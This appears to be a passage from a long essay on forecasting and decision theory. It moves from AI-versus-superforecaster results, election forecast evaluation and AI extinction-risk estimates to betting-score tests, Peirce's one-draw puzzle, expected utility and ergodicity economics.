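The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The difference is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. An AI had meanwhile won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

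A second, less direct comparison suggests the same conclusion. ForecastBench is a running test of AI forecasters. Early in 2026, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A calibrated forecaster would lose that much by moving every forecast 13 percentage points in the wrong direction. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, and many of these questions concern novel, one-off events.

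The superforecasters last gave forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the organisers have to estimate how well the superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the organisers also list this problem among their caveats. The Metaculus test avoids it because people and AI systems answer the same questions at nearly the same time.

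Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions what the scores measure. On the market questions, ForecastBench shows each AI the current market price. A forecaster that copies this price will look well calibrated and score well without any judgement of its own. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the tested forecasters had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested, though the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came close. So parity between people and machines on these questions could mean that they are equally skilled, or partly that both stay close to the same market.

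### Four hundred years of elections

Forecasting tournaments get their evidence by pooling hundreds of different questions, but people interested in one kind of event have much less data. Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite 60 per cent in every US presidential election, while a critic thinks favourites win 70 per cent of the time. If the forecaster is right, the share of wins after n independent elections has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/n), or 0.49/√n. The gap of ten percentage points equals two standard errors when n is about 96. With one election every four years, that takes nearly 400 years, and the United States has held only 60 presidential elections so far.

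Even 100 elections will often be too few. If favourites win 70 per cent of the time, the observed share will fall short of the two-error margin about half the time. The critic would need about 300 elections to have a 95 per cent chance of clearing it.

*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long a skilled forecaster needs to build a better record than a pundit who tosses a coin. A forecaster who picks the winner 75 per cent of the time, as FiveThirtyEight had done in four elections, is ahead after one election with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 per cent, behind with probability 12.5 per cent, and otherwise level. The forecaster's chance of being ahead reaches 95 per cent only after 24 elections, or 96 years. At 55 per cent accuracy, this takes 2,236 years.

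Telling two good forecasters apart is harder still. Suppose the favourite's true chance is always 89 per cent, and one forecaster says 89 while a rival says 85. The first gets the better Brier score only if favourites win more than 87 per cent of elections, and it takes 2,588 years before this is 95 per cent likely. It takes so long because 89 is close enough to 87 that luck can easily put the rival ahead. But the rival's error raises the expected Brier score by only 0.04², or 0.0016, so few voters would have much reason to care which of the two they read.

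Forecasters often reply that each election supplies results from fifty states and the District of Columbia. Grimmer and colleagues show why this helps less than it seems to. Polls tend to be wrong in the same direction in many states at once. If the forecasts for N places in each of T elections have the same variance σ², and any two in the same year have a correlation ρ, then the measured accuracy has variance

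σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding places shrinks only the first term. With ρ = 0.3, fifty states are equivalent to about 3.2 independent results per election, and a million precincts to only 3.3. They also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating it as exactly true. It took 84 years of elections to show that this model was better than *The Economist*'s on state-level Brier scores, and 4,000 years were not enough to show it on the average error in electoral votes.

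Grimmer and colleagues see no good evidence for claims of superior skill in presidential forecasting. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls had an average error of 0.9 percentage points of the two-party vote, and forecasts based on conditions such as economic growth had an average error of 1.0 points. This does not show that the forecasts are bad. A forecaster with a long record in other elections may well deserve some trust in a presidential one, but Grimmer and colleagues point out that this requires a strong assumption, because a model that works for Congress may not work for the presidency.

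### From next month to the end of the century

Anyone who relies on a track record makes an assumption of that kind, and the assumption becomes more doubtful the less the new question resembles the old ones. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the questions that ForecastBench has resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Tetlock's experts of the 1980s and 1990s did worse as the horizon lengthened, and their accuracy approached chance at about five years. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but considers it an open problem how fast this success decays on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts of how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

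Old long-range forecasts are of limited help. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many were too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted a "central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, that forecast was right if "wide" means thousands of people but wrong if it means billions.

Rare events cause a different difficulty, because the Brier score barely penalises large relative errors in their probabilities. If an event has a chance of 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the forecast is ten times too high, but the expected score rises by only 0.009², or about 0.00008. Saying 60 per cent for an event with a chance of 50 per cent raises it by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score despite being badly wrong about the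 probability of every disaster. Real evidence against the 1 per cent figure would require about 300 independent cases without a disaster, which would happen only about 5 per cent of the time if the figure were right.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked the same people about near and distant events, so that their accuracy on the near ones could help in judging their forecasts of the distant ones. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.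 The near-term scores therefore give no reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction over the other's, although the figures differ by a factor of about eight.

### The dispute over AI risk

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to estimate such a probability. The first is to count past cases, but this requires a reference class, and nothing in the past is similar enough. The second is to derive the number from a theory. This works for an asteroid, whose path physicists can calculate, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgement, and they thought that expressing a judgement as a number does not make it a measurement. They also didn't think a forecaster's record on other questions could help much, because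 nobody can measure skill at predicting events this rare. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons they can examine, and these estimates do not qualify. They preferred policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

Scott Alexander had answered such objections a few months earlier, in the Astral Codex Ten post defending single numbers. He imagined that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an outstanding record, put the chance of President Biden's impeachment at 17 per cent. Unlike 38 per cent, that number would fit the team's record, since events to which they give 17 per cent happen about 17 per cent of the time. Other good forecasters would also arrive at something close to it, and the team would adjust it sensibly as news came in. An oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who used another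 number. If someone still refuses to call it a probability, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

This is a good argument about impeachment, because we can check every property Alexander lists on similar questions. For extinction, we cannot check the first property, and the second does not hold. Alexander himself put the chance of AI destroying humanity by 2100 at 20 per cent, about fifty times the median superforecaster's estimate. He accepts that people should hold such numbers more tentatively than political forecasts, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a tentative opinion. Someone who says "fairly unlikely" has made the same judgement in a form that is harder to compare with other people's.

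He also denies that the number is meant to replace an argument. He compares reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases the listener learns that informed people find certain arguments convincing, and can go and read those arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still insist that a government should act on the arguments. So the two sides disagree less about whether people may state such numbers than about how much weight the numbers should have once critics have examined the reasons behind them.

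Since then, it has become possible to check some forecasts about AI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of them in October. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own article of March 2025 also projected too slow a pace up to the end of 2026, though many readers had accused it of falling for company hype.

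Forecasters did better in other assessments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7, and that most of the other medians were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they marked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent.

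All these results are evidence about how well people forecast the speed of AI progress, but they provide less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because the errors are related. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue will all be too low, just as polls can be wrong in the same direction in many states at once. A person's probability of extinction also depends on how likely catastrophe would be if very powerful AI existed, as well as on how likely such AI is. Todd's scores give superforecasters a reason to raise their probability of very powerful AI, but no outcome so far has tested their probability that it would lead to catastrophe.

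### Testing by betting

All the methods above depend on averages over many forecasts, and most of the calculations assume independent events. Glenn Shafer proposes a test that does not assume independence, and he summarised it in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2026. You treat each forecast as an offer to bet at the corresponding odds, and bet imaginary money against the forecaster. You start with one unit and never add more. Your *betting score* is the factor by which you have multiplied that unit.

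Suppose a forecaster keeps saying 0.5 and you think the chance is 0.7. Each time, you put 70 per cent of your capital on the event and 30 per cent against it. At odds of 0.5 a winning stake doubles, so your capital is multiplied by 1.4 if the event happens and by 0.6 if it does not. If eight of ten events happen, you finish with

1.4⁸ × 0.6² ≈ 5.3.

If the forecaster is right, the two factors are equally probable and average 1, so your expected capital stays at 1. The probability of ever reaching 5.3 can then be at most 1/5.3, or 19 per cent, because a higher probability would by itself push the expected capital above 1. This is weaker evidence than the ordinary test gives, since eight or more successes in Kolmogorov's example of the ten patients had a probability of about 5 per cent. But here you may check your capital after every event and decide whether to continue, which would invalidate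 the ordinary test. If the next ten events go the same way, your capital rises to 28 and the bound falls below 4 per cent.

The events can be as different as you like. In general, if you give an event probability q and the forecaster gives it p, your capital is multiplied by q/p when it happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it does not. Here is an invented example:

| Event | Forecaster | You | Result | Your capital is multiplied by |
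|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president wins re-election | 60% | 75% | Happens | 1.25 |
| A ceasefire lasts until June | 30% | 20% | Does not happen | 1.14 |
| A court overturns a new law | 50% | 70% | Does not happen | 0.60 |

You end with 0.86 units, so you have failed to discredit the forecaster. The test works as long as the forecaster makes each forecast before its event and takes account of what has happened so far. The events don't have to be repeated, and the forecaster doesn't have to say how the three are related.

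The Metaculus scores have the same form. If the pros had bet against the bots' forecasts in this way on fifty yes-or-no questions, they would have multiplied their stake by about 22,000 at an average bot score of −20, and by 1.14 at the latest average of −0.26.

Shafer states five principles for using such scores:

1. *Testing by betting.* If you obtain a large betting score without ever risking more than your initial stake, you discredit the forecaster.
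2. *Multiple discredit.* If you test several forecasters of the same outcome at once and get a large score against each, you discredit all of them. You have multiplied every unit you staked, and so also the total.
3. *Cournot's principle, disciplined.* If a forecaster has consistently withstood a certain betting strategy, you may predict that the forecaster will withstand a similar one in future.
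4. *Point prediction.* If bets that the forecaster has withstood can reproduce a payoff, you may use their cost as a prediction of it. For example, ten tickets at 0.3 each, on ten different events, pay one unit for every event that happens. They cost 3, so you may predict about three events.
5. *Statistical estimation.* A prediction about something nobody will observe can support a conclusion about a related unknown. If an instrument has measured known lengths with small errors, you may predict a small error for an unknown length, and infer that the length is close to the reading.

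He sets no threshold for what counts as a large score. How discrediting a score is depends partly on the reputations of both sides, and he finds cautious, expert betting over many rounds more persuasive than a lucky gamble. The bettor must also choose bets before seeing the outcome, for the same reason that Kolmogorov's Principle B requires the event to be chosen in advance.

A betting score also shows how much a single event can count against a forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7, you can multiply your stake by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, by betting all of it against the event and winning. If a forecaster gave a war one chance in a thousand and it broke out, you could have multiplied your stake by a thousand by betting on it. A single outcome can therefore discredit a forecaster who called it nearly impossible, but not one who gave a probability of 70 per cent.

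One event can allow many bets if forecasters revise their probabilities. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) applies the condition that, before anyone votes, today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, since a forecaster who expects the probability to rise should raise it now. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Suppose a candidate's probability falls from 90 per cent to 10. Someone who bought a ticket on the other side for 10p can then sell it for 90p, which is a betting score of 9. If the forecast is sound, the chance of such a large swing is therefore at most one in nine. A forecaster whose probabilities regularly swing this far is overreacting to news. But someone who says 50 per cent until the votes are counted will always pass this test, so passing it does not show that a forecaster is good.

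Betting against a forecaster reveals little when there are few events to bet on. If favourites win 70 per cent of presidential elections and a forecaster always says 60, a bettor who knows the true figure will typically need about 140 elections to multiply the stake by 20. The third principle also raises the reference class problem again, this time for forecasts instead of patients. It permits a prediction only about betting strategies "similar" to those the forecaster has already withstood, so someone has to decide whether a question about AI in 2100 is similar to one about next month's elections.

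For extinction itself, the possible scores are lopsided. If someone bets everything against Alexander's 20 per cent and humanity survives until 2100, the stake grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is too little to discredit his forecast. If humanity does not survive, a bet on extinction at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent multiplies the stake by 263, but nobody will be alive to record the result.

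## Why should probability guide a choice that is made only once?

A trader who relies on good forecasts can expect to profit over hundreds of trades. Why someone with only one decision to make should rely on them is less obvious. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who anticipated the propensity theory, raised this puzzle in 1878. In his example, a person must draw one card from either of two packs and will never draw again. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness, and a black card brings eternal misery.

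The mostly red pack seems plainly the right choice, but Peirce at the time defined probability as the proportion of cases in which a kind of inference leads to the truth. The inference "this card comes from the first pack, so it is red" succeeds 25 times out of 26 in a long series of draws, but this person draws only once. Peirce thought that having acted according to reason would be no consolation if the card were black, and that the person could only call a red card a happy accident.

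He thought the puzzle also arises in ordinary life. Everyone takes a limited number of risks before dying, so nobody can be certain that their results will match the probabilities. A lifetime of risks differs from the single draw only in degree.

### Peirce's unlimited community

Peirce concluded that people cannot be logical if they care only about themselves. Their interests must extend to a community that includes all reasoning beings and has no fixed end. If its members always follow the probabilities, they will succeed in the right proportion of cases, even if each of them draws only one card. Peirce asked people only to recognise that someone must care this much about the community to be fully logical, not to make heroic sacrifices themselves. He admitted that nobody can know whether the community will last forever, so he made hoping that it will a requirement of logic.

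The American philosopher Hilary Putnam found this answer unbelievable in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*. Faced with eternal misery, he would choose the mostly red pack mainly to avoid that misery himself, without thinking about how humanity benefits from a rule that people should follow probabilities. Cheng replies in *Peirce's Puzzle and Logical Sentiment* that Putnam misread Peirce, whose "logical sentiment" was neither altruism nor self-interest. That may answer the complaint about motives, but it leaves unclear why other people's draws should give this person a reason to prefer one pack.

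The community's series of draws also happens only once. If a thousand people draw from mostly red packs, about 962 of them will probably get a red card, but that "probably" applies to a single series of a thousand draws. Kolmogorov met the same difficulty when he tried to explain the figure of 0.9999 by repeating a series of tosses. A bad result is less probable in a larger community, but it remains possible in any finite one.

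### Rules for preferences

Decision theorists usually start from a person's preferences instead of frequencies. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that represents how much the person values it. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Although expected utility is an average, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) point out in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that the famous arguments for maximising it do not depend on averages over time or over people. They cite the arguments of Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage.

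Peirce's packs show how such an argument can work without appealing to a long run. Suppose someone paints 24 of the red cards in the first pack black. This makes the result worse if the person draws one of those cards, and changes nothing otherwise, so the original pack is better than the painted one. But the painted pack now has 25 black cards and one red, like the second pack. Anyone who sees no reason to prefer either of these two packs should therefore prefer the original first pack to the second.

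The averaging comes from replacing outcomes with gambles of equal value. Suppose a patient will choose a treatment once. Recovery has utility 1 and death has utility 0. The patient is indifferent between living with a chronic illness and a gamble with a 0.7 probability of recovery and a 0.3 probability of death, so the illness has utility 0.7. An operation leads to recovery with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2. A drug leads to recovery with probability 0.5 and to chronic illness with probability 0.5.

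The patient can replace the illness with the gamble that seems equally good. The drug is then worth as much as a chance of recovery of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

The drug's expected utility is 0.85, which is better than the operation's 0.8, so the patient should take the drug. The patient will take it only once, however, and will never experience a utility of 0.85.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In a 1954 book, Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He required people to follow the rule that many of Ellsberg's subjects broke and to rank all their options consistently. He also required that anyone who would rather stake a small prize on rain than on snow make the same choice with a large prize. In his theory, considering rain more probable than snow means preferring to stake a prize on rain. With some further rules, he proved that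 a person's preferences determine a single probability measure and that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

On this account, nobody can think that the first pack is more likely to yield a red card and still prefer to draw from the second. But someone who prefers the second pack can obey all of Savage's rules by being confident that its only red card will come up. To show that this person is mistaken, we have to add that people should give every card in a well-shuffled pack the same credence of being drawn.

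People can also reject the rules themselves. Putnam doubted that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. Someone may be torn between a religious life of self-denial and a life of pleasure. If they were indifferent, making the life of pleasure slightly more attractive would lead them to choose it, and Putnam thought it might not. His objection matters here because people often choose a way of life only once. Thalos (2017) goes further in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, arguing that neither expected utility theory nor its rivals, which also reduce risk to a single number, satisfactorily answer the practical question of how to choose.

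### A principle with no further reason behind it

Putnam himself thought that people have a "primitive" obligation to act on probabilities, which they cannot derive from anything else. Telling the person that a red card is more probable from the first pack only repeats the advice to expect what is probable. Telling them that this policy succeeds more often in the long run doesn't help either. If that were the only reason to be reasonable, it would grow weaker as people approached death and had fewer choices left. Putnam concluded that advice about how to achieve one's goals has no firmer foundation than ethics.

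Under Lewis's Principal Principle, people should match their credences to known chances. Savage's rules don't include this requirement, but it can serve as a basic rule of the same kind. If the chance of drawing red from the first pack is 25/26, the person's credence should be 25/26, and the rules for preferences then determine the choice.

The principle needs care even in this simple case. Once someone has shuffled the pack, the top card is already red or black, so on Lewis's theory its chance of being red is 1 or 0. But the mostly red pack is still the right choice. A defender of the principle can use the chance before the shuffle, as long as the person choosing has learned nothing since about the order of the cards.

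We cannot use a basic principle to persuade someone who demands a further reason for it. But the same is true of the rules of logic, since any argument for them has to use some of them.

### Pooling different decisions

Höltgen looks for a reason in the results people get. A person who makes each decision only once can still add up the results of many decisions. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. Both the events and the predictions can differ completely from one another.

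Let pᵢ be the prediction for event i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let uᵢ(1) and uᵢ(0) be the person's utilities in the two cases. Höltgen proves that

Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)]

if the predictions are calibrated on sets of equal utility. This condition means that the predictions for all events with the same utility if they happen must add up to the number of those events that happen. The same must hold for all events with the same utility if they do not happen. The left side is then the total utility the person receives, and the right side is the total expected utility.

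In this invented example, Nora makes five decisions that she will never face again. Failure has utility 0 in each case.

| Decision | Probability of success | Utility of success | Expected utility | Result | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a short cut to a wedding | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Succeeds | 10 |
| Appeal against a parking fine | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Fails | 0 |
| Bid for a painting | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Succeeds | 10 |
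| Apply for a job abroad | 0.7 | 40 | 28 | Fails | 0 |
| Send a novel to a publisher | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Succeeds | 40 |
| Total | 3.0 | | 60 | 3 successes | 60 |

The three predictions for smaller prizes add up to 2, and two of those attempts succeed. The two predictions for larger prizes add up to 1, and one attempt succeeds. Nora therefore receives the 60 units she expected, although she could not tell from her forecasts which attempts would succeed. If she had won all three smaller prizes and neither of the larger ones, she would still have had three successes but received only 30 units. This is why Höltgen requires calibration on sets of equal utility and not just overall.

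The result also gives a reason to maximise expected utility. If the predictions for two policies are both calibrated in this way, the policy with the higher total expected utility also has the higher actual total. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses one unit of utility and getting wet without one loses three. On 100 days with a calibrated forecast of 30 per cent, rain falls on 30, so always carrying an umbrella loses 70 units and never carrying one loses 90. With a forecast of 20 per cent, the losses are 80 and 60. The best policy is to carry an umbrella when the forecast is above 25 per cent.

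The guarantee depends on calibration, which nobody can check until the events are over. Höltgen argues that a method's good record is evidence of future calibration if the new cases resemble a sample from the same population. If a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a population, fewer than 0.4 per cent of possible samples of 500 cases will show an average excess below 0.05. But a person faces only one set of cases, and still has to assume that it is not one of the few misleading samples.

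Pooling also fails when one decision outweighs all the others. Suppose Nora faces Peirce's choice as well, and assigns a utility of 1,000,000 to a red card and 0 to a black one. If she chooses the mostly red pack, her total expected utility is about 961,598, but she will receive either 1,000,060 or 60. Her other five decisions make almost no difference to the total. The draw is the only event in its set of equal utility, so the predicted number of red cards is 25/26, while the actual number must be 0 or 1.

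Höltgen recognises the problem and thinks people should justify policies instead of single actions, though he holds that a good record still gives some reason to trust a single prediction. He also suggests that people may sensibly be more cautious about a few grave decisions than about many small ones. This is reasonable advice, but it does not explain why a policy's success in other decisions should matter to someone whose happiness depends entirely on this one.

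### Bets that compound

Nora's gains add up, but gains and losses of money often compound. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, describes a bet on a fair coin in which heads raises the player's wealth by 50 per cent and tails lowers it by 40 per cent. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who gets one head and one tail, in either order, ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their original wealth, a loss of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95).

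The table shows what happens to a player who starts with $100 and bets everything in each round.

| Rounds | Expected wealth | Wealth if half the tosses are heads | Chance of ending below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 | 75% |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 | 62% |
| 100 | About $13,150 | $0.52 | 86% |
| 1,000 | About $1.5 × 10²³ | Practically nothing | 99.99% |

A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. Collins simulated 10,000 players over 100 rounds in *Ergodicity economics: a primer*. Their average wealth was $16,697, but the richest player held 70 per cent of all the money.

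A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over time equals its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic. Peters argues that economists have wrongly treated expected values as if they described what happens to one person over time. He objects that an expected value averages over copies of the player in parallel universes, who cannot share money with the player. He proposes that people maximise the rate at which their own wealth grows. Under this rule, they should refuse to bet all their wealth on the coin but could stake a quarter of it each round. Each round would then increase their wealth by 12.5 per cent or reduce it by 10 per cent, so a win and a loss together would leave them slightly richer (1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125).

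Economists reply that they do not tell people to maximise expected money. Since Daniel Bernoulli's work in 1738, many have measured utility by the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, notes that someone with this utility function would refuse the bet. Peters agrees, but he thinks economists should explain the refusal by how wealth compounds instead of by the person's psychology. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, show that people who maximise growth can also be described as maximising expected utility, with a utility function that depends on how their wealth changes.

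The two theories differ over whether the same person should become more cautious when gains and losses multiply wealth rather than add to it. In an experiment that Peters cites, 18 people in Copenhagen did become more cautious. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten of each person's 312 choices in each condition counted towards the payment, and that bets which multiply wealth are harder to assess. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Peters, updated participants' wealth after every choice and again found strong evidence for the growth theory's predictions. These experiments are evidence about how people choose, but they don't settle how people should choose.

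Doctor and colleagues also reject the claim about parallel universes. Anyone who considers a risky choice has to imagine results that may never happen, and nobody needs to receive the average of them. They add that growth rates can give terrible advice over a short period. Suppose a person has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that last three rounds:

- Process A certainly divides wealth by 1,000 in each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent.
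- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000.

Process B has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the person with $10 million, so almost everyone would choose it. But A has the higher growth rate. Measured in powers of ten, A's rate is −3 a round, while B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. B's rate is so low because of a rare disaster that probably won't happen in three rounds.

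This is a strong objection to using the growth rate for every decision, but it counts equally against logarithmic utility, which also ranks A above B. An economist can choose a different utility function that treats a thousandth of a cent as practically no better than nothing. Doctor and colleagues add that, besides maximising their final wealth, people want to avoid sudden drops in income and to spend more while raising children.

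Someone who takes Peters's bet only once will gain 50 per cent or lose 40, and has to decide whether the possible gain justifies the risk. Neither the average gain of 5 per cent nor the typical loss of 5 per cent can result from a single bet. For someone who takes it a hundred times, compounding matters a great deal, and expected wealth describes the likely outcome very poorly. But 14 per cent of such players will still end up richer than they began. The typical result gives a player a reason to refuse only if they should expect to be among the other 86 per cent, and Peirce's puzzle was why anyone should expect the more probable result in a series that will happen only once.
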